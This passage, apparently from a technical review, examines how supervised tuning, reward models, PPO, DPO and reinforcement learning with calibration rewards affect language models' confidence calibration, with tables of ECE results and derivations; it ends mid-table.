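| Model | TriviaQA, one wording | TriviaQA, six wordings | Natural Questions, one wording | Natural Questions, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.792 | 0.836 | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing barely helped the base model but closed about half of the chat model's gap on both datasets. A tester who samples from a single wording therefore partly measures how the chat model responds to that wording. The chat model will look worse relative to the base model than it would if the tester averaged over several wordings.

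Cox and colleagues also estimated how much of the total spread came from differences between wordings. With two wordings and six answers to each, the share on Natural Questions was 25.5% for the base model and 32.1% for the chat model. They expected a share of about 17% even from a model insensitive to wording, because random sampling also makes the groups of answers differ. The chat model was more sensitive on TriviaQA too, though the gap was smaller.

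They sampled the Llama models at a temperature of 0.6, which may explain part of the gap. A low temperature makes a model with concentrated probabilities repeat itself even more, leaving less variation to measure. They attribute the chat model's sensitivity to RLHF, but Llama 2's chat version also went through supervised fine-tuning, which could be responsible instead.

### Models whose calibration did not worsen

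None of the six chat models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested kept its base model's calibration, nor did any of the Llama-based chat models in earlier tests by He and colleagues. Llama 3.1 70B came closest, with calibration error increasing by 0.022 from the weights and 0.029 from the template.

Models that also accept images may be an exception. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found no consistent difference in the calibration of several multimodal models before and after fine-tuning, on nine datasets that included both image and text questions. This may be because the models tested before fine-tuning weren't base models like those in the other tests. Developers often build multimodal models on language models that have already had chat training, so the models may have lost calibration before the first measurement.

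Huang and colleagues found another exception among the models they tuned themselves. On MMLU-ProX, a harder multilingual benchmark with up to ten options per question, Mistral 7B's average ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.132 after tuning on OpenHermes and to 0.129 after tuning on Tulu 3. The base model was poorly calibrated on this benchmark, and tuning raised its accuracy from 23.8% to 27.5% and 31.2% respectively. On GlobalMMLU, where the base model was better calibrated, both tuned models had a higher ECE than the base model. The improvement therefore seems to depend on the benchmark, and at least part of it may come from the higher accuracy.

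## Testing supervised instruction tuning on its own

Supervised instruction tuning (SFT) uses the same log loss as pretraining, so it isn't obvious why SFT should harm calibration. If minimising log loss tends to correct overconfidence on web text, it should do the same on example instructions and responses.

One difference is repetition. Pretraining text is mostly new to the model, but in SFT developers often train on a much smaller dataset for several epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the data. As noted earlier, a model that has memorised its training examples can lower its loss by raising its confidence towards 1. Suppose its confidence on new questions also rises from 0.7 to 0.99, although it is still right on only 70% of them. Counting all other answers as one alternative, its expected log loss there rises from 0.611 to

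$$-0.7\ln 0.99 - 0.3\ln 0.01 = 1.389.$$

Log loss would correct this overconfidence if training continued on new questions, but it can't do so on questions the model has memorised.

The other difference is that the test questions may not resemble the tuning data. Suppose the tuning questions are easy, and the model gets 95% of them right with a confidence of 0.95. If it keeps that confidence on exam questions but gets only 60% right, it is overconfident by 0.35, even if it has memorised nothing. Zucchet and Linderman's finding that average entropy equals average log loss after supervised fine-tuning doesn't rule out either problem, because it concerns the training data.

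### How to isolate the stage

To test SFT separately from the rest of post-training, a tester has to do the tuning:

1. Score a base model.
2. Tune several copies of it, changing one thing at a time, such as the dataset, the number of trained weights or the loss.
3. Save a checkpoint after every epoch.
4. Score each checkpoint on held-out examples from the tuning dataset and on unrelated tasks, using the same prompts throughout.
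5. Report accuracy and average confidence beside ECE, and repeat the tuning with different random seeds.

Step 4 helps separate the two explanations. If calibration gets worse on held-out tuning examples from one epoch to the next, the model is probably overfitting. If calibration stays good on those examples and gets worse only on other tasks, the difference between the tuning data and the tests is a more likely cause.

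### Tuning data, LoRA and the number of epochs

Zhu and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment on LLaMA-7B with two datasets. The first, Alpaca, contains 52,000 instructions and responses that a GPT model generated from 175 human-written seed tasks. The second contains 11,000 exchanges that volunteers wrote for the OpenAssistant project. The researchers trained the model for three epochs and repeated their three pretraining tests (next tokens, names of entities and MMLU) with a short instruction, such as "Finish this sentence:", added to the prompt.

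Training all the weights on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, while OpenAssistant did less harm. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, perhaps because it followed the instructions better. Its ECE then rose quickly in later epochs. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so the change in calibration came mostly from changes in confidence. Zhu and colleagues cut both datasets to the same size. If that size was about 11,000 examples, each epoch had only about 86 updates to the weights, so the damage can happen quickly.

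They also compared full tuning with LoRA. Their LoRA adapter had about 4 million weights, while the model had nearly 7 billion. LoRA gave better calibration than full tuning on all three tests, and further epochs of LoRA often raised ECE by only about 0.001. After one epoch of LoRA tuning on Alpaca, the model was also better calibrated on MMLU than the base model.

These results fit the overfitting explanation, since a small adapter has less capacity to memorise examples and extra epochs give a model more opportunity to do so. But the learning rate was 15 times higher for LoRA than for full tuning, and the learning-rate schedules also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of trained weights.

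Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca did more harm because its examples are more alike. When they converted the responses to vectors and plotted them, Alpaca's formed dense clusters and OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. They acknowledge that this explanation is mostly intuition. The two datasets also differ in who wrote them and in style, so a cleaner test would vary only the diversity of a single dataset.

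### Three models and three tuning datasets

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, provide a broader comparison. They tuned Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on Alpaca and on two much larger and more varied collections, Tulu 3 and OpenHermes. They then tested each model on MMLU, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. All the prompts included five solved examples. These are the ECEs after ordinary SFT:

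| Model | Tuning data | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.099 |
| Mistral 7B | Tulu 3 | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 0.071 | 0.041 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 0.113 | 0.162 | 0.070 |
| Llama 3 8B | Tulu 3 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenHermes | 0.038 | 0.063 | 0.065 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Alpaca | 0.343 | 0.127 | 0.131 |
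| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 0.341 | 0.082 | 0.086 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 0.353 | 0.125 | 0.131 |

For Mistral and Llama, Alpaca gave the worst calibration on every test, which supports the idea that small, uniform datasets harm calibration more. Machine-written text doesn't seem to be the problem in itself, because OpenHermes is also machine-written and gave these two models their lowest calibration errors on MMLU. Gemma's error on MMLU, however, was about the same with all three datasets, so a large and varied dataset didn't help it.

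The HellaSwag column is less reliable. Accuracy on that test ranged from 27% to 55%, and guessing would give 25%, so some of the low ECEs may be misleading, like Pythia's on MMLU. The HellaSwag results for Mistral and Gemma after tuning on Alpaca are also identical in every figure, including accuracy, so one set may be a copying error.

The table doesn't include the base models, so it can't show how much SFT changed their calibration. The later multilingual study by Huang and colleagues makes that comparison on GlobalMMLU. Mistral 7B's ECE rose from 0.041 to 0.053 after tuning on OpenHermes and to 0.066 after Tulu 3, much less than the sixfold rise described earlier for Gemma 2 2B on OpenHermes. The average entropy over the answer options also fell less for Mistral, from 1.86 to 1.56, than for Gemma, from 1.79 to 0.95. Four equally likely options appear to score 2 on this scale.

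SFT can therefore leave calibration nearly intact. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests of free-form answers, too, an SFT version of Mistral-7B stayed close to its base model in calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration, which fairly describes many finished chat models but not every SFT run.

### Effects on discrimination

SFT can also change how well confidence separates good answers from bad ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested this with six models, three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics) and 12 confidence measures. It uses the word "calibration" for the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures discrimination. To compute it, the tester discards the least confident outputs first and measures how quickly the average quality of the rest improves. A score of 1 means the confidence ranks the outputs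 perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than random discarding.

The ratio got worse after SFT in 112 of the 216 combinations and improved in 104, so the paper concludes that the direction of the change is unpredictable. But the near-even split may come partly from how the measures were scored. Average token probability and average token entropy moved by almost the same amount in opposite directions in all 18 combinations of model and task, which would happen if the analysis had counted high entropy as high confidence. By average token probability alone, discrimination improved in 13 of the 18.

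The number of epochs still matters, since the ratio for a single measure fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. Developers who use a confidence score to flag doubtful outputs should therefore retest it on the exact checkpoint they plan to use.

### Training the format without the answer

He et al. suggest that SFT causes overconfidence because it trains two things at once, the format of a reply and the choice of answer. They tuned Llama 13B to decide whether pairs of questions from Quora are duplicates and to reply with an answer letter in brackets. They computed the loss only on the opening bracket in one version, only on the letter in another, and on both in a third.

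They then tested the models on MMLU without solved examples. The model trained only on the bracket had about the same accuracy, confidence and ECE as the base model with five solved examples. Both models trained on the letter were overconfident. So a model can learn to reply in a new format without losing its calibration, at least in this simple setting. They call the method a proof of concept because there is no clear way to divide an open-ended response into format tokens and answer tokens.

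They attribute the overconfidence to each tuning example having only one correct response, which they say pushes the model's uncertainty about the answer towards zero. But pretraining text also has only one next token at each position, and a single target makes the model certain only if it can work out the answer or has memorised it. In this experiment, the model may have learned high confidence on an easy two-way choice and kept it on harder exam questions. Scoring the model on held-out Quora pairs would help to check this.

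### Test data that differs from the tuning data

Huang, Lu and Zeng also attribute miscalibration to the difference between tuning and test data. They rely on a theorem that gives an upper bound on a model's error on unfamiliar data. The bound contains the term $d/\sigma_{\min}$, where $d$ is the number of features in the model's hidden state and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how independent the features are. If several features carry nearly the same information, $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero and the bound becomes very large. Earlier work found that fine-tuning makes features less varied, so Huang and colleagues infer that SFT can harm calibration.

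This argument is a weak explanation. The theorem gives an upper limit, and a higher limit doesn't mean the error rises. For features scaled to equal variance, $\sigma_{\min}$ is at most 1, so the term is at least $d$, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B. The squared error between two sets of probabilities can't exceed 2, so the theorem doesn't usefully limit the error of such a model before or after tuning.

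There is also some direct evidence against a general loss of variety during SFT. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured the effective rank of hidden states, roughly the number of independent directions they use, through the training stages of a Tülu model based on Llama 3.1 8B. The effective rank fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, unlike during SFT and DPO. This result covers one model and uses a different measure from $\sigma_{\min}$, so it doesn't rule out the explanation for other models.

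The simpler version of the explanation, that a model carries over confidence from easier material, doesn't depend on the theorem and fits the Yoruba results described earlier.

### Answers the model did not know

Another theory is that SFT teaches a model to answer questions even when it does not know the answer. If the tuning data includes a question about an obscure person's birthplace, and the model has never learned it, SFT trains the model to name a specific place anyway.

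In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S base model. For each fact, they drew 170 answers using ten prompts and classed the fact as unknown if none was right. They then built tuning datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best result on a development set, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned only a few of the unknown facts, and removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and they now lowered its accuracy on new questions. With half the examples unknown, that accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8%. With only unknown examples, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on facts the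 base model knew well fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented most of this. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions at the early stop and 55.6% after 50 epochs, and 61.8% of its answers were correct at both points.

In this experiment, unknown facts therefore lowered accuracy through overfitting. But Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, so their results don't establish that unknown facts cause miscalibration. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that may link the two, which is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

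*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) did examine calibration and reached the opposite conclusion about unknown data. It found that examples the model already knew caused overconfidence, while new knowledge improved calibration. A training method that treats known and unknown examples differently reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

The two sets of results may describe different points in training. Training on a question the model already answers correctly can only raise its confidence in that answer, whereas a confident wrong answer produces a high log loss, so training lowers the model's confidence in it. Once the model has memorised the correct answer, this correction stops and the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found can begin. Measuring ECE after every epoch, separately for models tuned on known and unknown facts, would test this.

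### Label smoothing as a test of overfitting

If SFT harms calibration by pushing confidence towards 1 on memorised examples, changing the target should reduce the harm. Label smoothing does this. Ordinary log loss has a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others. With $K$ classes and a smoothing rate $\beta$, the targets become

$$1-\beta+\frac{\beta}{K} \;\text{ for the correct class and }\; \frac{\beta}{K} \;\text{ for each of the others.}$$

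With four classes and $\beta = 0.1$, the smoothed targets are 0.925 for the correct class and 0.025 for each of the others. Suppose a model has memorised an answer and raises its confidence from 0.925 to 0.999, dividing the rest equally among the other three classes. Its ordinary log loss falls from 0.078 to 0.001, but its smoothed loss rises from 0.349 to 0.601. Training with smoothing therefore pushes the confidence back down.

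Huang, Lu and Zeng repeated their SFT runs with $\beta = 0.1$. The cells give MMLU ECE without and with smoothing:

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in every combination of model, dataset and test, and accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 percentage points. For Gemma tuned on Tulu 3, accuracy went from 53.3% to 53.1%. If that model was overconfident at every confidence level before smoothing, its average confidence was about 0.87, and smoothing lowered it to between 0.51 and 0.55. For Gemma tuned on OpenHermes, smoothing lowered ECE on GlobalMMLU from 0.317 to 0.044, slightly below the base model's 0.051. Smoothing helped Llama models with 1 and 3 billion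 parameters much less, and Huang and colleagues link this to the models' large vocabularies and small hidden states.

The experiment is good evidence that SFT doesn't have to cause severe overconfidence, since the same base model and tuning data can produce almost the same accuracy with far better calibration. However, Huang and colleagues chose the best of several learning rates for each model. If the smoothed and unsmoothed runs used different rates, smoothing wasn't the only thing that changed.

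The improvement from label smoothing is weaker evidence that overfitting was the cause. Smoothing lowers confidence, which will help any overconfident model, including one that has carried over its confidence from easier questions. It also makes log loss improper. If an answer is right 70% of the time, the smoothed loss with four classes is lowest at a confidence of $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.025 = 0.655$. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a push towards underconfidence that cancels the overconfidence from tuning.

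The SFT targets in these runs also covered every token in the vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma 2, rather than four classes. The target is about 0.9 for the correct token and about 0.0000004 for each wrong one. If a model matched these targets exactly when answering a multiple-choice question, the correct letter would still have more than 99.999% of the probability shared among the four letters. The targets alone therefore can't explain why Gemma's confidence on MMLU fell so far. Huang and colleagues show that smoothing acts approximately as a penalty on the gaps between the largest logit and the others. If smoothing shrank those gaps in general, the effect could carry over to MMLU, whether or not the model had memorised its tuning data.

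A more direct test would measure the calibration of smoothed and unsmoothed runs after each epoch, on held-out tuning examples as well as on MMLU. If overfitting is the main cause, the unsmoothed model should start out well calibrated on the held-out examples and become less so as it memorises the training set.

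## Testing reward models, preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised tuning trains a model to predict example responses. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning train it to produce responses that earn a high score, so the log-loss argument for calibration no longer applies to its answers. The argument still applies to the reward model, because developers train it with log loss to predict which of two responses people prefer.

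### Scoring the reward model

A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number, $R(x,y)$. Developers usually start from the SFT model and replace its output layer with a layer that gives a single score, as Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, describe. For each pair in which a person chose response $y_c$ over response $y_r$, the loss is

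$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a preference probability. A difference of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.82 that people prefer the higher-scoring response. A single score isn't a confidence, since adding 10 to every response's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

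To test calibration, the tester takes response pairs that the developers held out of training and computes the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response in each. These probabilities run from 0.5 to 1, and the tester compares them with how often people chose that response. A margin of 1.5 between the two scores gives a probability of about 0.82. If people chose the higher-scoring response in only 70% of the pairs with margins near 1.5, the reward model is overconfident there by 0.12.

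The result of a calibration test depends on what the labels record. Suppose each person has a 70% chance of preferring one response over another. If the dataset stores the majority vote of five people, that response wins 84% of the time. A reward model trained on such votes can be calibrated for panels of five and overconfident about individuals. Removing close pairs from the training data has a similar effect, because the reward model then trains only on clear-cut choices and may give margins that are too large for close ones.

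A reward model's calibration also concerns people's preferences, which can differ from the truth. If people choose a fluent wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60% of the time, a calibrated reward model gives the wrong answer a 0.6 probability of being preferred.

### How a stated confidence changes the reward

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence. They used about 3,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better response with a worse one. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response, drawing high values at random from 7 to 10 and low values from 0 to 3, and included a prompt that explained the scale.

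The table gives the share of pairs with each result. The last column shows the hardest case, where the worse response has high confidence and the better one has low confidence.

| Reward model | Better response wins, no confidence added | High confidence beats low, same better response | High confidence beats low, same worse response | Worse response wins with high confidence against low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
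| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| The same Llama model after correction | 82% | 64% | 38% | 31% |

(Tulu 2 is a language model trained with DPO. It has no separate reward model, but its probabilities imply a reward for each response.)

Both dedicated reward models nearly always gave the higher score to the more confident version, even when the response was the worse of the two. The preference was much weaker in Tulu 2. The better and worse responses can differ in length and tone as well as correctness, so the test doesn't isolate wrong answers.

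The cause of this behavior in the reward models is also unclear. Preference datasets generally lack explicit confidence figures, so the bias may come from a general association between high numbers and quality. Adding an irrelevant line, such as "Page: 9", would help test this. The counts also give equal weight to tiny and large score differences, although large ones affect training far more.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. In the first, they trained the reward model further on four versions of each pair, so that high confidence raised the score of the better response and lowered the score of the worse one. They call the result a calibrated reward model, though this kind of calibration is different from agreement between the model's preference probabilities and people's choices.

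The second correction leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence line, scores the remaining response as $\hat r$, and then adjusts the reward:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards and $s$ is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $\hat r$ is 2 and the average is 1, a confidence of 0.9 raises the reward to 2.8 and a confidence of 0.1 lowers it to 1.2. For a response that scores below average, low confidence earns more.

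However, the adjusted reward doesn't favour accurate confidence. Suppose a response has a 70% chance of scoring 1 above the average and a 30% chance of scoring 1 below it. The expected adjustment is $0.8(s-0.5)$, which is highest at $s = 1$ rather than at the accurate value, 0.7. The formula penalises confident bad answers, but maximising it would push the model's stated confidence to either 1 or 0.

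### What PPO did to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO and tested them on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. These are the ECEs of Llama's stated confidence when it answered directly:

| Dataset | SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | The same, corrected reward model | PPO with adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
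| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |

They conclude that ordinary PPO worsens calibration compared with SFT, but their full results are more mixed. ECE fell in 13 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, including 9 of the 12 for Llama. For a model that is overconfident at every level, accuracy plus ECE equals average confidence. This sum rose in all 24 combinations, by at most 2.3 percentage points. PPO therefore probably did make the models state higher confidence, but ECE often fell, it seems mainly because accuracy rose by more.

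The sum was also above 0.86 in every combination before PPO began. Most of the overconfidence in these models' written figures was already there after SFT.

The middle columns of the table give better evidence about the reward model. In ordinary PPO, the prompts didn't ask for a confidence, so the reward model's bias towards high figures had little opportunity to affect training. In the next run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, and ECE rose on all three datasets. Using the corrected reward model with the same prompts gave a lower ECE in all 24 combinations. Those two runs were meant to differ only in the reward model, so its bias very likely caused some of the overconfidence.

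A lower ECE didn't always make the confidence useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. With the corrected reward model, Mistral's ECE on SciQ fell to 0.011 when it answered directly, but its AUROC was only 0.51, barely better than chance.

Leng and colleagues also added the same confidence comparisons to the DPO loss, which improved discrimination in some cases. On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.189 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72. Ordinary DPO on the same additional pairs reduced ECE only to 0.346, so the extra data accounts for less than half of the drop in ECE.

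### Why maximising reward concentrates probability

Even if responses never mention confidence, training for reward changes how the model distributes its probability. In RLHF, developers normally limit this change with a penalty on the KL divergence between the tuned model $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. For one prompt, training aims to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

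where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so we subtract $\lambda\bigl(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\bigr)$ and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\bigl(r(y)/\beta\bigr),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

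Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.70 and answer B a probability of 0.30. If A's reward is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds of A by $e^2 = 7.39$. The new probability is

$$\frac{0.70 \times 7.39}{0.70 \times 7.39 + 0.30} = 0.945.$$

With $\beta = 1$ it would be 0.86, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it would be above 0.9999. Real training runs may stop well short of the optimum, but they push toward it.

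A reward difference of 1 corresponds to a preference probability of 0.73, so if the reward model is calibrated, 73% of people prefer A. But the tuned model gives A 94.5% of the time. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* calls this preference collapse, where a model favours one response more strongly than people do. A model that started at 50/50 would match people's preferences exactly with $\beta = 1$ and favour A too strongly with any smaller value.

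Whether 0.945 is a calibration error depends on what the reward adds to the model's knowledge. Suppose the reference model is calibrated, so that A is right on 70% of such questions. If the reward favours A on all of them, perhaps because A sounds more familiar, A is still right only 70% of the time, and the tuned model is overconfident by 0.245.

Now suppose the reward favours the right answer 88% of the time, whichever answer the reference model prefers. When it favours A, the chance that A is right is

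$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.88}{0.70 \times 0.88 + 0.30 \times 0.12} = 0.945,$$

so the higher confidence is justified. If the reward favoured the right answer only 60% of the time, the chance would be 0.78 and a confidence of 0.945 would be too high. Tuning multiplies the odds by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. The result is calibrated only if the reward provides evidence of that strength, and the objective has no term that makes the two equal.

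No reward is available for a new question, so the model's higher confidence is justified only if training made its answers to new questions more accurate.

### Before and after preference tuning

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three public models: the base Mistral-7B, a version trained with SFT, and that SFT version after further training with DPO. On full-sentence answers, semantic calibration worsened mainly after DPO. Like other comparisons of public checkpoints, this one can't separate the effect of the DPO loss from that of the preference data.

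The paper attributes the difference to the loss, because pretraining and SFT use a proper loss and DPO doesn't. This needs some explanation, since the DPO loss looks much like log loss:

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right).$$

This loss is proper for predicting which response a judge will prefer, but that prediction is different from the model's probability of writing the response. If 73% of judges prefer one response, the loss is lowest when the expression in brackets equals 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model then has to multiply its odds of writing the preferred response rather than the other by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the dataset has only one judgement per pair, a model that has memorised the pair can keep lowering the loss by raising these odds further.

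Preference pairs usually contain whole responses, so explaining overconfidence on multiple-choice questions takes a further step. *Restoring Calibration* proposes that the tendency to favour one response carries over to favouring one answer option. It reports top-answer ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201 for four tuned models on a mixture of MMLU, medical and elementary science questions. These figures don't show how common overconfidence is, because the researchers chose models with notably poor calibration. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B chat model partly because its calibration was decent.

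Vicuna 7B, one of the four models, also weakens the evidence linking calibration error to preference tuning. The paper classes it as an RLHF model but describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. Vicuna had the lowest ECE of the four, at 0.142, so supervised tuning alone may have produced an error not far below those of the DPO models.

### A result with little further harm

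Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had little effect on calibration. They started with LLaMA-7B after three epochs of instruction tuning on Alpaca. They trained the reward model on GPT-4's rankings of responses that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML gave to Alpaca instructions. They then ran PPO for three epochs, training only a LoRA adapter. ECE didn't rise significantly on next tokens, entity names or MMLU, and further epochs of PPO didn't make it worse.

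Several differences could reconcile this with the Mistral result:

- **The starting model.** The Mistral SFT model was fairly well calibrated before DPO. Zhu and colleagues began PPO after instruction tuning that had generally harmed calibration, so some of the possible damage may already have happened.
- **The amount of change.** A LoRA adapter trains few weights, and it also limited the harm from SFT in their earlier runs. A larger $\beta$ or shorter training would likewise keep the model closer to its starting point.
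- **The confidence.** The Mistral comparison used the meanings of sampled sentences, while Zhu and colleagues used probabilities of single tokens. Preference tuning could make a model repeat the same answer to an open question without changing its letter probabilities much.

Leng and colleagues' results fit the first explanation, at least for stated confidence, because their SFT models were already very overconfident and PPO made them only slightly more so. To distinguish the three explanations, a tester could tune one well-calibrated SFT model separately with DPO and PPO on the same preference pairs, using several values of $\beta$. Plotting the ECE of each confidence channel against the KL divergence from the SFT model would show whether one method harms calibration more than the other at the same divergence.

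### Which tuned models can recover

*Restoring Calibration* also tests whether a tuned model can regain calibration without losing accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned the four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, computing the loss only on the answer. They tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used for tuning.

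| Model | ECE, same datasets | Accuracy, same datasets | ECE, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 → 0.024 | 62.3% → 64.1% | 0.121 → 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 → 0.038 | 43.4% → 44.8% | 0.085 → 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.054 | 62.1% → 66.1% | 0.133 → 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.065 | 63.3% → 65.1% | 0.132 → 0.042 |

The overconfidence from earlier tuning was therefore largely reversible. The models also kept most of their performance when GPT-4 or GPT-4o compared their responses with those of other models.

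The paper explains this with an accuracy threshold, the highest accuracy that a model can reach with zero calibration error. It calls models below the threshold "calibratable" and models above it "non-calibratable", because by definition a model above the threshold can't have zero calibration error. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows where the threshold lies for a given architecture.

The threshold is better understood as a limit of practical fine-tuning than of calibration itself, because a model of any accuracy can reach a top-answer ECE of zero by always giving that accuracy as its confidence.

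The experiments on more accurate models are less convincing. The researchers computed the loss on the questions as well as the answers, which raised Llama's accuracy to 89.6% with an ECE of 0.088. They then added a calibration-error penalty to the loss. At the recommended strength, Llama's accuracy fell to 83.4% and its ECE barely changed, at 0.090. Olmo and Mistral also lost accuracy with almost no change in ECE. Only Vicuna's ECE fell clearly, from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy also fell, from 83.2% to 60.2%.

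Training Llama on the calibration term alone gave an ECE of 0.0002 but an accuracy of 25%, the same as guessing. A low calibration error is easy to reach if training doesn't reward right answers.

### Rewards for right answers only

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The automatic check removes any bias towards confident wording, but the reward still does not encourage the model to report doubt. The same answer gets the same reward whether the model writes "100% sure" or "30% sure" beside it.

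The same reward also affects the confidence that a tester gets by sampling. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, A has a 60% chance of being right and B has a 40% chance. If the model answers A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Without a KL penalty, the best strategy is always to answer A. The semantic confidence is then 1, although the answer is right only 60% of the time. Log loss would instead have favoured probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Always giving the best guess is sensible for a model that has to answer, but its probabilities then no longer express its uncertainty.

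### Rewards for accurate confidence

One remedy is to have the model write a confidence $c$ after its answer and to include that figure in the reward. With a Brier reward, a right answer earns $-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$-p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2.$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $c$ is $2(p-c)$, which is positive below $p$ and negative above it, so the expected reward is highest at $c = p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.7 gives an average reward of −0.21, compared with −0.30 for a confidence of 1 and −0.25 for 0.5.

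The Brier reward alone is seriously flawed because a model could earn the maximum by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. At $c = p$, the expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is zero both for an answer that is certainly right and for one that is certainly wrong.

Damani and colleagues address this in RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) by adding 1 to the reward for a right answer. The expected reward at $c = p$ is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model gets the highest expected reward by giving its best answer and stating the true chance that it is right. Tan, Lin and colleagues believe that RLCR was the first successful use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning and calibration at the same time (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, 2026).

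Tan and colleagues compare a wider range of rewards. They write $f(c)$ for the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ for the reward for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. The table applies several of their schemes to a question on which the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. The last column gives the expected reward for stating a confidence of 0.3. That choice maximizes the expected reward under every scheme except the first, where the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

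| Scheme | Right answer, $f(c)$ | Wrong answer, $g(c)$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
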